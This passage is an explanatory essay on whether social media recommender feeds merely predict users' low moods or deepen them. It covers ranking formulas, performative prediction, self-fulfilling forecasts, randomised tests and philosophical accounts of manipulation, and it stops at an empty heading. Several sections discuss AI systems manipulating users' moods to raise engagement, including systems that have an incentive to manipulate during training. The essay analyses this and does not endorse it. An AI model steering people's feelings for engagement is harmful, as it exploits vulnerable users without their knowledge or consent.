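# Do recommender systems manipulate users' moods or only predict them, and how could one tell?

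## How a feed ranks content, and what mood is

A recommender system is software that selects items from a large stock and ranks them for a particular person. Online shops, film services and the large social media platforms all use such systems. On social media, the result is the feed, the personalised, ranked sequence of posts or videos that appears when a user opens the app. The systems learn from engagement, which means recorded behaviour such as watch time, likes and returns to the app. A person's mood affects what she watches, which may in turn affect her mood. Critics and defenders of the platforms disagree about whether a feed only predicts how someone in a low mood will behave or also deepens the mood. If it does deepen the mood, a further question is whether that amounts to manipulation.

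Suppose a user's relationship has ended and her work has gone badly this week. On Friday night, she is scrolling through a short-video app in bed when she sees a video of a man talking about his first night alone after a divorce. She watches it to the end, then watches it again, without pressing any buttons or commenting. By Sunday, much of her feed is break-ups, bereavements and slow piano music, and she still feels low.

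### From candidates to a ranked feed

No platform can score every video for every user in the moment an app takes to open, so ranking begins with a fast first pass that gathers a shortlist of candidates. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the code that X published in 2025 from the finished timeline back to its sources. They found a pool of about 1,700 posts, partly from accounts the user follows and partly from strangers whose posts match a model of her interests. Filters before and after scoring remove posts that are older than 48 hours, that she has already seen, or that X has flagged as unsafe.

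For each remaining candidate, a machine-learning model estimates how likely the user is to take each of several actions. The version that X released in January 2026 predicts 15 actions. The list in PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* includes liking, replying, sharing, watching a video, lingering on a post ("dwell time"), tapping "not interested" and blocking the author, but no feelings. Facebook has over 100 prediction models, according to its owner, Meta. Some estimate how long a person will watch a video, and others draw on surveys that ask whether a post was "worth your time". That question is closer to asking about people's experience, but it doesn't ask about their mood.

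The estimates rest on other people's behaviour as much as on the user's own. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a primer from the Knight First Amendment Institute, explains that most systems use data on how similar users engaged with similar posts. It also estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years and skips half of what they see leaves records on over half a million videos.

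A formula then combines the estimates into one number:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Each p is the predicted probability of an action, and each w is the weight the platform assigns to that action. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, point out that the probabilities are forecasts about users, whereas the weights are a judgment by the platform. In the 2023 version of X's formula, a reply had a weight of 13.5 and a like 0.5. The weights X published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5.0. Such changes can alter feeds even when users haven't changed. Outsiders often cannot see the weights. Bekavac and Mayer found 30 weights in the 2025 release, all set to 0.0 by default, with the real values kept outside the published code.

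TikTok's formula appears to have the same shape. *What Makes TikTok Tick* summarises an internal document that leaked to The New York Times in 2021: the score adds up the predicted chances of a like, a comment and a play, together with the expected playing time, each multiplied by a value. The same document treats time in the app and repeat visits as the main drivers of daily active users, the figure that the company most wanted to raise. Another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute gives the commercial reason, which is that long sessions and frequent returns represent attention that a company can sell to advertisers. (A prediction that someone will come back tonight looks only a short way ahead; systems that optimise over long periods are a separate matter.)

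Platforms may also want their users to be happy. According to the Knight primer, they still rank by engagement because nobody has a good way to measure how showing one post at one moment affects a distant goal like happiness, whereas every post gets a tap or a skip within seconds.

The app shows the top of the list, after inserting advertisements and applying some rules for variety, and logs what the user does. The log affects later rankings in two ways. The user's latest views become inputs to the next round of predictions, possibly within the same session, and engineers periodically retrain the model on everybody's logs, which changes the predictions for similar users. The log contains no reactions to videos that the feed did not show. It is also distorted by position, because people give more attention to whatever is near the top, so the system has to estimate how much of a view reflects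 the viewer's taste and how much reflects the ranking.

### Three videos and no variable for sadness

Suppose an app predicts three actions, with a weight of 1 for finishing a video, 4 for liking it and 2 for returning to the app the same day. With invented probabilities, it might rank three videos as follows.

| Video | Finish, like, return: ordinary week | Score | Finish, like, return: bad week | Score |
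|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divorce monologue | 0.30, 0.02, 0.50 | 1.38 | 0.85, 0.02, 0.52 | 1.97 |
| Comedy sketch | 0.60, 0.08, 0.50 | 1.92 | 0.45, 0.07, 0.50 | 1.73 |
| Noodle recipe | 0.50, 0.05, 0.50 | 1.70 | 0.40, 0.05, 0.50 | 1.60 |

In the bad week the monologue scores 0.85 × 1 + 0.02 × 4 + 0.52 × 2 = 1.97 and moves from last place to first. The user is no more likely to press "like" than before. Her higher chance of watching to the end accounts for 0.55 of the 0.59 rise. If the platform raises the weight on likes from 4 to 12 and every prediction stays the same, the comedy sketch scores 2.29 and the monologue 2.13, so the sketch leads again. The sad monologue's place therefore depends on both her behaviour and which behaviour the platform chooses to reward.

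*What Makes TikTok Tick* reports that Wall Street Journal reporters set up over 100 automated TikTok accounts in 2021 and concluded that viewing time, repeat viewings and pauses carried the most weight in TikTok's recommendations.

None of this requires a variable called "sadness". The Knight primer illustrates this with matrix factorisation, a technique made prominent by a film-prediction contest that Netflix opened in 2006. The method starts with a grid that has a row for each user, a column for each video, and a number in each cell for how much that user engaged with that video. The algorithm computes a short list of numbers for each user and each video, so that combining a user's list with a video's list roughly reproduces the number in their shared cell. In the primer's toy example, the numbers correspond to how funny and how informative the videos are, although the algorithm has no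 label for either. Social media platforms have too many posts for this exact method, so many of them instead represent users and posts as points in a space, with similar ones closer together, and learn the positions from the same kind of behavioural record.

Personal traits can emerge in the same way. Some Netflix users complained that the thumbnails they saw seemed to match their race, and the company replied that it did not ask users for their race. According to the primer, both can be true, because viewing histories contain enough information to reconstruct something close to the category. Similarly, if people who replay one video about loss tend to replay others, the system will place those videos close together and move a user who starts replaying them closer to them. The videos' shared feature may be grief, but it could as easily be slow speech or the hour at which people watch. Evidence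 is needed to show whether real feeds vary with low mood.

### Mood, emotion and depression

A mood is a lasting, diffuse feeling state, such as gloom, irritability or cheerfulness. An emotion, such as grief over a person or anger at a remark, is shorter, usually more intense, and directed at something. "Affect" covers both. *A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* (Hasan and Bunescu, 2025) takes this distinction from the psychologist Klaus Scherer, who puts attitudes, or stable likes and dislikes, in a separate category. Other psychologists prefer scales to categories. James Russell and Lisa Feldman Barrett describe a person's "core affect" by how pleasant and how activated she feels. On these scales, gloom and anxiety are both unpleasant, but gloom is low in activation and anxiety is high.

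The distinction between moods and emotions is disputed. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites a textbook that says moods lack an identifiable trigger, but notes that parts of the textbook's definitions are controversial. The user's low mood has an obvious trigger, yet most people would still call it a mood, because by Friday it affects how she feels about everything, not only the break-up. *Affective Shifts*, a philosophical paper, describes how emotions "diffuse" into moods and moods "crystalize" into emotions. Sadness about a former partner may spread into general gloom, which the monologue may then turn back into grief about him. So a video can make her cry for two minutes without changing her mood, and a test that records only her reaction to that video will not show whether her mood changed.

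Clinical depression is a disorder, distinct from regular mood changes. According to *Depression*, a World Health Organization fact sheet, a depressive episode lasts most of the day, nearly every day, for at least two weeks, and may bring disturbed sleep, changes in appetite, low self-worth and thoughts about dying. Two viewings of a divorce monologue don't show whether the user is heading toward depression.

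### Systems designed to use mood

Some recommenders do have a variable for mood. Hasan and Bunescu reviewed 207 papers on affective recommender systems, which are designed to take users' affective states into account, and sorted the systems by whether they target attitudes, emotions, moods or a mixture. Music services are a common example. One might estimate from the time of day and recent listening that a listener is tense, and therefore choose relaxing tracks. The short-video app responds to mood only indirectly, when low mood changes the user's behaviour, which changes the app's predictions and then the feed.

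This difference matters for testing. An engineer at the music service can compare the mood estimate with what listeners report, or remove it and see how the playlists change. The video app may have no such part to remove. The music service's designers must also decide whether to match a listener's mood or change it, which the app's engineers need not do. Hasan and Bunescu mention both aims, writing of aligning recommendations with the user's current mood and elsewhere of upbeat films for someone who wants a lift. A feed can affect how its users feel even without a mood variable, and a designer may have added one only to help tense people unwind.

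### Seeing two things together, and changing one of them

Suppose the platform observed in its records that people who see more sad videos are in lower moods. The two could go together because low mood leads people to sad videos, because the videos lower their mood, or because something else, such as a break-up, causes both.

To intervene is to change one of the two deliberately and then look at the other. For example, a researcher could toss a coin for each of 2,000 users and remove half of the sad videos from the feeds of those who get heads. The coin toss is unrelated to events in the users' lives, such as break-ups, so the two groups start out with about the same average mood. If their moods differ after a week by more than chance would explain, the change to the feed caused the difference. An experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, published in 2014, was an intervention in this sense.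 In the Harvard Gazette's *‘Lately, my algorithm is trash’*, the historian of science Rebecca Lemov recalls that the experimenters altered people's feeds without their knowledge and looked at how they then behaved.

Li and Gao face the same difficulty in their study of misinformation. Existing records show that false stories spread differently from true ones, but the ranking system had already determined who saw what, so the records cannot show whether human attention or the system's design caused the difference. Li and Gao therefore built a simulation to test what would have happened to the same posts under a modified recommender.

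A recommender can rank well from observation alone. It can put the monologue first just because people with the user's recent history tend to finish such videos. But showing her the monologue changes her evening, and the log doesn't record how that Friday would have gone if she had seen the comedy sketch instead.

### Mirror or maker

The Knight primer warns against asking whether an algorithm pushes people down rabbit holes or merely follows their natural behaviour, because such effects emerge from users and algorithms together. People still give one answer or the other, and each has good arguments in the case of the user with the bad week.

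On one description, the feed reflects the mood she was already in. Her week went wrong before the app did anything, and it showed her sad videos because she paid attention to them. TikTok (2023) states that its feed "reflects preferences unique to each user", and treats finishing a longer video as a strong sign of interest. People in low spirits have long looked for sad songs, and she may want to hear from a man who has been through the same thing. *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (Milton, Runningen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people with mental illness found support and ways of coping through such feeds. If she wants something else, she can tap "not interested", which may have a real effect. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* found that predicted negative feedback carried a high weight in Twitter's published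 formula. The system also has limited ability to predict what she will respond to. The Knight primer puts the chance that a user engages with a recommended post at under 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok, and adds that hardly any psychological insight goes into the ranking. Even a feed full of one topic may not change how a user feels about it. In the Harvard Gazette piece, a 17-year-old whose feed had filled with posts about the school prom says that she doesn't think it changes how she feels about prom. If this description is right, the user would have had much the same weekend without the app.

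On the other description, the feed shapes her, or at least her weekend. She did not ask for the monologue; the system showed it to her and counted two viewings as interest, although people also stare at things that hurt them. The platform chose to reward watching, and with different weights she would have seen comedy that Friday. Each sad video she finishes raises the score of the next, so one chance video can lead to many more, and by Sunday her apparent taste for them is partly a result of having seen so many. Emily Weinstein, who works with teenagers at Harvard's education school, compares feeds to "fun house mirrors", which reflect people's interests with distortions. The user may also have little of the control that the first description relies on. Milton and colleagues held workshops with 21 people who had anxiety, depression or post-traumatic stress disorder, and found that they could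 not clearly connect what they did on a platform with how their feeds changed and how they felt afterwards. This testimony comes from a small group and does not measure any feed's effect on mood. But it does make the user's Sunday feed a poor guide to what she would have chosen, and it leaves open the possibility that with a different feed on Friday night she would have been over the worst by Sunday.

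## Four different claims, and why usage records cannot separate them

People who argue over whether the feed predicted the user's low mood or manipulated it often have different claims in mind. Four claims need separate names:

- Tracking: what the feed shows varies with her mood, whether or not any part of the system represents mood.
- Influence: the feed's selection makes her mood different from what it would have been under another feed.
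- Instrumental use: the system selects content because of the change in mood it produces, as a means to more engagement.
- Manipulation: the feed influences her in a wrongful or defective way. Accounts differ on whether such influence must be hidden, intended, careless or harmful.

Each of the first three claims can be true while the next is false. For example, a feed can track a user's mood without influencing it. Suppose her mood over the weekend depends only on how she sleeps and whether her sister calls. She lingers on sad videos because she is low, and the app ranks them higher, but she would have felt the same on Sunday after two days of noodle recipes.

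Now suppose the sad videos do keep her low, and the app ranks videos by how likely she is to watch them that evening. It puts the monologue first because people with her recent history finish it. This is influence without instrumental use, because the app would have put the monologue first even if it had no effect on anybody's mood.

Instrumental use can occur without manipulation. If she asks the app to cheer her up on Sunday evenings, it might learn which videos lift her mood and select them for that reason, and she might open it more often as a result. Few people would call this manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example from education, in which a system that orders maths exercises to improve learning has to change what students believe to be useful.

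A later claim can also be true when an earlier one is false. A service that shows everybody the same grim news may influence moods without tracking them. On accounts that count carelessness as enough for manipulation, a platform could manipulate people without using their moods as a means to anything. Carroll and colleagues also separate manipulation from incentives. In their sense, a system has an incentive to do something if doing it would raise its reward in training. It may never act on that incentive, because it has too little data or training. And a system with random settings could, by an extraordinary fluke, behave just as a manipulative one would.

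So a feed can predict and manipulate at once. It may correctly forecast that the user will finish the monologue, and showing her the monologue may also deepen her gloom. A platform's defense that it only predicts what people will watch works only if watching has no effect on how they feel, and an accurate forecast of watching cannot establish that. A critic who points to a screen full of break-ups has, at most, evidence of tracking.

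### Forecasts that bring about what they forecast

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a false view of a situation that leads people to behave in ways that make it true. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, drop the requirement that the view be false at the start. On their definition, a prediction is self-fulfilling when a person or system treats it as credible and uses it, and that use affects the outcome in a way that makes the prediction come true. The use can be fully automatic, as when a computer predicts that a shopper will like a product and shows them an advertisement for it.

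The app forecasts that the user will finish the monologue if the app shows it to her. Merely showing it doesn't make the forecast true, but the app can make that outcome more likely in two less obvious ways. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the mathematics of forecasts that influence what they predict, describes one, in which a platform predicts that a visitor will like a video, displays it prominently, and thereby makes her more likely to click on it and watch. The other is through mood, because if Friday's sad videos keep the user low, she is more likely to finish Saturday's.

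Suppose the app forecasts on Friday that she will still be watching break-up videos on Sunday, and it fills her feed accordingly. She is indeed still watching them on Sunday. Applied to her, the distinctions that King and Mertens draw give three possible histories:

- Without the videos she would have recovered by Sunday. The forecast changed the outcome, and King and Mertens call it "transformative".
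- The videos kept her low, but without them an email from her former partner would have done the same. The forecast is "operative", because it produced an outcome that would have come about anyway.
- The email alone kept her low. The videos would have brought her down again if she had cheered up, but she never did. The forecast is "self-securing", and it did not produce the outcome at all.

A comparison with another feed would detect an effect on her Sunday mood only in the transformative case, even though the videos also produced her mood in the operative case. Influence, as defined above, is a difference from what would have happened otherwise, so it doesn't cover everything people might mean by "the feed made her sad".

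A forecast can also come true because it changes what people record. When police send extra patrols to a predicted crime hotspot, they tend to record more crime there, even if people in the area behave as before. Similarly, a user's apparent taste for sad videos can grow only because the feed supplies more of them.

King and Mertens use "process mistake" for the error of treating something as fixed when one's own activity affects it. An engineer makes this mistake if he assumes that a user's appetite for sad videos doesn't depend on what the app shows her. Nobody has to intend the app's effect on her. The people who build the prediction model can answer that they only forecast, and the people who build the ranking can answer that they only act on forecasts. The mistake is also hard to notice, because nobody has a reason to investigate a forecast that comes true. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen's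 *Making a Murderer* describes a case from criminal justice. A court imprisons a defendant because a risk tool rated him likely to reoffend, and prison is the main cause of his later crimes. The rating turns out to be correct, but mainly because the court acted on it.

One famous study avoided this difficulty by using random forecasts. In the 1960s, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson gave the children of an elementary school an intelligence test and told the teachers it could identify pupils about to "bloom". They then picked about 20% of the children at random and gave the teachers their names. Eight months later, those children had gained more in IQ than the others. Because the names carried no information about the children, any reliable difference had to come from what the teachers did with the forecast.

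### Learning the user and steering the user

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that nobody could forecast an economy reliably, because a forecast with enough authority would change what people did. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied in the 1950s that some forecast can still come true after publication, provided that the outcome varies with the forecast without sudden jumps. Their argument can be shown on a graph with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the resulting outcome on the vertical axis, both from 0% to 100%. An unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge must meet the diagonal somewhere, and there the outcome equals the forecast. A forecast's accuracy is therefore no evidence that it didn't affect the outcome.

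Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in an earlier paper also called *Performative Prediction*, brought this idea into machine learning. Performative prediction is prediction whose use changes the thing predicted. Let θ stand for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that appear once that model is in use. Risk(θ, D) is the model's average error on data D. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that it has itself brought about:

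θₛ = arg min over θ of Risk(θ, D(θₛ))

("Arg min" means the value of θ that makes the expression smallest.) A model is performatively optimal if no other model would do better on the data that the other model would bring about:

θₒ = arg min over θ of Risk(θ, D(θ))

In the definition of stability, the data stay put while one compares models. In the definition of optimality, the data change with each model.

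Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and their algebra also works for sad videos. In this example, which uses invented numbers, X is 1 for users who have had a bad week and −1 for users who have had a good one. The model forecasts that a user will finish a sad video with probability 0.5 + θX. The true probability is 0.5 + (0.2 + 0.2θ)X. The first 0.2 doesn't depend on what the app does, while the 0.2θ is the app's effect. When the forecast is higher, the app shows more sad videos to people in a low mood, which keeps them low and makes them more likely to finish the next one.

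| Model | Forecast, bad week | True rate, bad week | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0, treats all users alike | 50% | 70% | 0.250 |
| θ = 0.20, after one retraining | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| θ = 0.25, stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| θ = 0.33, optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The engineers start with a model that treats everybody alike and find that 70% of users in a bad week finish the video. They retrain the model to forecast 70%, and the true rate rises to 74%. They retrain again, and after a few more rounds both numbers settle at 75%. At that point the forecast is exactly right and further retraining changes nothing, although without the app's effect on people the rate would have been 70%. (Retraining settles down like this when people react mildly enough to the model and the error measure is well behaved; Perdomo and colleagues show that otherwise it may never settle.)

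The optimal model overstates the rate by almost seven percentage points, yet it has the lowest average error in the table. Its exaggerated forecasts push users towards behaving in one way almost every time, which makes the users easier to predict.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the error of a new model θ, which replaces an old model φ, into two parts:

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

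The first part is the new model's error on the old data, and a company reduces it by learning about its users. The part in square brackets is the change in error that comes from the change in the data, and a company reduces it by steering its users. In the first retraining above, the error falls from 0.250 to 0.194. Learning accounts for 0.040 of that drop, because the new model fits the old data better, with an error of 0.210. Steering accounts for the other 0.016, because users in a bad week have become more likely to finish sad videos and users in a good week less likely. The engineers did not intend to steer anyone, and they cannot tell from the 0.194 alone how much of the improvement came from each source.

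The data a stable model produces also never count against it, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such models to echo chambers. A stable model can still be a bad one. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that a forecaster can pass every test of whether its forecasts match outcomes and still explain none of the variation in the outcomes. Suppose, as an extreme case, that users do whatever the feed implies. If the app forecasts that they will finish half of all sad videos, they finish half, so checking the forecast against the records reveals no fault, even though it is useless for any single video. If the app instead forecasts that they will finish every sad video, they do, and the forecast is right each time.

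Forecasts can defeat themselves as well as fulfil themselves. When a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and fill it up. Similarly, an app that predicts a craving for break-up videos may show so many that the user gets bored. Platforms also rank content to get engagement, not only to minimise forecasting error. Perdomo notes that the framework's error measure can be replaced by one that rewards a particular outcome, such as more watching. Steering users towards that outcome then improves the score directly, whether or not it makes them easier to predict. How far a real platform can steer its users, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call its performative power, has to be measured.

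### When a forecast works as a plan

If forecasts can change people, when does a forecast stop being a forecast? In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe uses "prediction" broadly, to cover orders and statements of intention as well as estimates of the future. "She will be in bed by ten" could be any of the three. Anscombe distinguishes them by what justification, if any, the speaker has for saying it.

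Her best-known example is a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. At the end the two lists may be identical. But suppose both lists say butter and the man has bought margarine. The shopper's mistake is in what he bought, and he wouldn't fix it by crossing out "butter". The detective's mistake is in what he wrote, so he should correct his list. Later philosophers called this difference "direction of fit". A record or an estimate is supposed to match the world, while a plan or an order is supposed to get the world to match it.

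This suggests a way to test a forecast, which is to check whether the app revises the forecast or tries to change the user's behavior when the two disagree. Suppose the app forecasts that a user will watch for 40 minutes on Sunday, and by 9 p.m. she has watched for 25. If the app lowers its forecast for the following Sunday, it is using the number as an estimate. If it sends her a notification about a new break-up song to make up the missing 15 minutes, it is using the number as a target. An ordinary ranking system has elements of both. If the model estimates an 85% chance that she will finish a video and she skips it, training adjusts the model. When users as a whole watch less than the company wants, the company adjusts the ranking weights, which changes what people see.

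The test does not require beliefs or desires. A thermostat has neither, but an observer can distinguish its setting from its temperature reading by watching which one changes when they differ. To that extent, the analogy holds for a recommender.

It holds less well for the reasons behind a forecast. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* says that, for Anscombe, a person who says what she is going to do expresses an intention, and does not merely predict, if one can properly ask her "Why?" in a sense that calls for her reasons. Nobody can ask the app why the monologue came first on Friday and get that kind of reason. Its engineers have reasons for building a model of watch time, but those are not reasons for showing this user that video.

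Performative prediction also makes it harder to tell why a prediction matches what a user does. Anscombe's detective doesn't influence the shopper, so his list matches the basket only because he watched carefully. A feed is more like a detective whose shopper can read his notes and sometimes buys what they list. His list and the basket may then match because he corrected the list, because the shopper followed it, or both. Both happened in the first retraining in the table above. The philosopher Ruth Millikan has described representations that both report a fact and direct behavior. A bee's dance indicates where the nectar is and sends other bees to it. A ranking score similarly estimates what the user will do and determines what she sees.

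King and Mertens hold that once everyone involved treats a "prediction" purely as a means to the predicted outcome, "prediction" is no longer the right word. Nobody involved with a feed may treat its score that way, even though the score works partly as an instruction. Direction of fit can therefore identify a target inside a system, but instrumental use requires that the system select sad content because of its effect on her mood. A company could pursue a 40-minute target for years with videos that don't affect anyone's mood.

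### Two worlds with the same records

Suppose a platform had far better records than any real one, covering a user's mood every day and everything she watched. Even these records may not show whether the feed influences her.

Let m be her mood on a scale where 0 is neutral and negative numbers are low, and let c be how negative the feed is. The feed matches her mood exactly, so c = −m. On a day when her mood is −10, the feed's negativity is 10. In World A, the content has no effect and her mood recovers by a fifth each day:

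next mood = 0.8m

In World B, she would recover faster if left alone, but negative content holds her back:

next mood = 0.5m − 0.3c

Because c is always −m, the second equation becomes 0.5m + 0.3m, which is again 0.8m. Starting from −10, the two worlds produce identical records as long as the feed matches her mood. The records differ only if somebody changes the feed, as in the last row of the table, which shows World B with a neutral feed (c = 0).

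| | Friday | Saturday | Sunday | Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A, matching feed | −10 | −8 | −6.40 | −5.12 |
| World B, matching feed | −10 | −8 | −6.40 | −5.12 |
| World A, neutral feed | −10 | −8 | −6.40 | −5.12 |
| World B, neutral feed | −10 | −5 | −2.50 | −1.25 |

The feed in World B delayed her recovery. With a neutral feed she would have been halfway back to normal by Saturday, but with the matching feed she is not quite halfway back on Monday. The feed did not cause her low mood, since the break-up and the trouble at work came first. Her mood improves every day in every row, so someone who looked only for users whose moods fell after they watched sad videos would miss the delay.

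The same records would also fit if the sad videos helped her. If next mood = 0.9m + 0.1c, the matching feed still gives 0.8m, but a neutral feed would leave her at −7.29 on Monday, worse off than with the sad videos. In this case she finds comfort in the man with the divorce, and a platform that removed his video to protect her would slow her recovery. So we can't tell from the records whether the feed improves or worsens her mood, or by how much.

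Records from more users wouldn't resolve the ambiguity if all their feeds follow the rule c = −m. For any given mood, the records would contain only one kind of feed, so there would be nothing to compare it with. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) prove a general version of this in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*. If a system's output is a fixed function of what it knows about a person, then without further assumptions no quantity of records can separate the effect of the output from the effect of the person's own characteristics.

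Instrumental use is no easier to identify from usage records. Two companies might both follow the rule c = −m in World B. At one, the rule came from a model that predicts what people finish. At the other, engineers found that people in a low mood scroll longer, and they built the rule to keep users' moods low. Every view and every mood score could be the same at both companies. To tell them apart, an investigator would have to look at how each system came to follow its rule, or at what each would do if sad videos stopped affecting mood. The records also omit much that bears on manipulation, including what the user knew about the feed and whether she agreed to it.

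Random variation in c would show whether the feed influences mood. Suppose the platform tossed a coin for each user every day to decide whether to make her feed 2 points more negative than it would normally be for her mood, or 2 points less. For users whose mood is −10, the next mood in World A is −8 either way. In World B it is −8.6 after the more negative feed (c = 12) and −7.4 after the less negative one (c = 8). Dividing this 1.2-point gap by the 4-point difference between the feeds gives 0.3, the figure in the equation for World B. Real moods also vary for unrelated reasons. If that variation has a standard deviation of about 5 points, the platform would need about 270 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level.

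The variation has to come from outside her mood. Her own ups and downs don't help, because the feed follows them. After a good night's sleep she feels better, the app shows her fewer sad videos, and m and c move together as before. Her occasional searches for sad songs don't help either, since she probably makes them on her worst days. A coin toss avoids this problem, as did the random draw of pupils in Rosenthal and Jacobson's study.

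Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify some ways to estimate a system's effect without deliberate randomisation. For example, a platform might show a block of sad videos only to users above a certain score. Users just above and just below that cut-off are nearly alike, so a jump in later mood there would suggest that the videos caused it. This works only if nothing else that affects mood changes abruptly at the cut-off, and without further assumptions it reveals the effect only for users close to it. The feed's response to mood might also follow a more complicated curve than mood's own recovery does. That can be enough to separate the feed's effect from the recovery, provided that the analyst is right about the shape of the recovery. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues ran simulations based on census data on income, in which an analysis that took the system's predictions into account did well when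 one of these conditions held. When none of them did, including the predictions made the analysis worse at forecasting outcomes under a new system.

Platforms have reasons not to randomise. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues mention users' welfare, citing the Facebook experiment published in 2014, and the commercial cost of deliberately making a service suit its customers less well. Their method also depends on companies recording what their systems predicted for each person at the time. A platform that already shows some videos at random to learn about new ones may have part of the evidence it needs, but only if it recorded which videos those were.

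## What makes an influence on someone's mood manipulative

Even if an experiment had shown that the sad videos kept the user low until Sunday, philosophers would disagree about whether the app had manipulated her. Most place manipulation between rational persuasion, which offers a person reasons she can weigh, and coercion, which leaves her with only one acceptable option. Emotional appeals usually fall between the two, as do a smile and a message of sympathy after a death. Wildman, Rietdijk and Archer point out in a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022) that a definition based only on this middle position would count every emotional appeal as manipulation. Philosophers therefore add further conditions, but they disagree about which ones.

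The standard example of manipulation is Iago in Shakespeare's *Othello*, who plants a handkerchief so that Othello will falsely believe that his wife is unfaithful. Iago is manipulative on nearly every account, because he hides what he is doing, deceives Othello, means to do harm, and doesn't care whether Othello has good reasons for his rage. A feed full of break-ups may have only some of these features, so it is manipulative on some accounts and not on others.

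### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. On their account, a manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. An influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by asking herself what was affecting her.

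Susser and colleagues start from the fact that people are under countless influences but seldom feel manipulated. A shopper can allow for a salesman's flattery if she notices it, but not for an influence she doesn't know about, and if she finds out later, she feels "played". They therefore see the deeper harm as one to her autonomy, her capacity to decide for reasons she recognises as her own. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply in the same journal, objects that someone can manipulate a person who remains fully autonomous. On this view, whether a technology reduces autonomy has to be tested empirically, because it doesn't follow from the definition of manipulation.

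Some manipulation also seems to happen in the open. Fischer (2022), in *Manipulation and the Affective Realm of Social Media*, mentions relatives who blatantly induce guilt, and advertisers whose appeals to feeling are common knowledge and still work. He adds that secrecy is too broad a criterion, since magic tricks and cheating at games are also secretive. Susser and colleagues reply that people who openly guilt or tempt others have usually tried to hide their strategy and failed, and that once the target sees the strategy, it becomes one more thing she takes into account. This is plausible for decisions but less so for moods, since a listener who knows that a song is designed to make her cry may cry anyway.

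A manipulator may exploit a person's low mood as a weakness or may change the person's mood. Wildman and colleagues draw a related distinction between manipulation that aims only at a feeling and manipulation that aims at what the feeling will make people do. Their example of the first is an internet troll who only wants to make people angry. For the second, they cite the Myanmar military's use of Facebook to stir up anger against the Rohingya and so build support for genocide. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as influence on decisions, so the troll falls outside their definition unless he also affects what his victims decide to do. Similarly, keeping a user gloomy counts only if her gloom affects a decision, such as whether to go on watching. The definition also covers a company that never changes her mood but deliberately and secretly uses her existing gloom to keep her watching.

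### Bypassing reason

On an older view, manipulation is wrong because it bypasses a person's reasoning, whether or not anyone hides it. The philosopher Allen Wood says it bypasses or undermines people's rational decision-making and disrupts ways of choosing that they would endorse if they thought clearly. Subliminal messages are a classic example.

The usual objection to Wood's view is that many acceptable influences also work through feeling. Carroll and colleagues mention graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking. A smoker may learn nothing new from them, yet they don't seem clearly manipulative. A defender of Wood's view can answer that a smoker who wants to quit would, on reflection, endorse deciding with those pictures in mind.

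Manipulation is harder to define for moods than for beliefs, because moods respond much less to evidence. Evidence can change the user's belief that her former partner lied to her, while her gloom may lift after a night's sleep or a walk. If every influence that bypasses reason is manipulation, then so is singing a lullaby. But if manipulation has to interfere with reasoning, and moods don't come from reasoning, perhaps nobody can manipulate a mood.

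Wildman and colleagues reply to the second worry that people don't choose their beliefs at will either, yet philosophers readily accept that beliefs can be manipulated. People also have indirect control over their feelings. They take anger-management classes, put on a comedy to cheer themselves up, or argue themselves out of a fear. Psychologists' categories for such strategies include managing one's situation, directing one's attention, and reappraising what has happened. Wildman and colleagues think we can speak of manipulation when somebody thwarts this control or exerts similar control over another person's feelings.

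This helps us judge music and sad films. People who go to a tragedy usually know roughly how it will make them feel, choose it for that reason, and leave after two hours. The film changes their mood without giving them reasons, but seeing it is one way they manage their own feelings. The user on Saturday may be in a different position. If she opens the app hoping for comedy and keeps seeing posts about bereavement, the feed is interfering with her attempt to direct her attention elsewhere.

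Wildman and colleagues classify it as unintentional manipulation by the recommendation algorithm when Spotify follows playlists such as "sad songs to cry to" with more slow songs. That seems hasty, because a listener who picks a playlist with that title has asked for sad songs and may want more of them. Their case is stronger when the recommendations become steadily more one-sided and the listener doesn't know how they work.

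According to Fischer, a manipulator intentionally changes how pleasant or unpleasant an option feels, while leaving the other person at least minimally free to refuse it. He accepts that manipulation partly bypasses reason, but denies that it must be hidden, deceptive, selfish or harmful. He treats moods as a separate target from brief feelings and emotions, because they affect a person's experience for longer and make some appeals more effective than others. He writes that you can seldom catch a melancholic with outright fun. A feed that offers a gloomy person gloomy videos might therefore hold her attention better than a cheerful one. But Fischer's account is morally neutral, since he thinks people sometimes manipulate others to benefit them. Even if the feed is manipulative by his definition, we still need a separate argument that it wrongs anybody.

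### Feelings that fit, and feelings that do not

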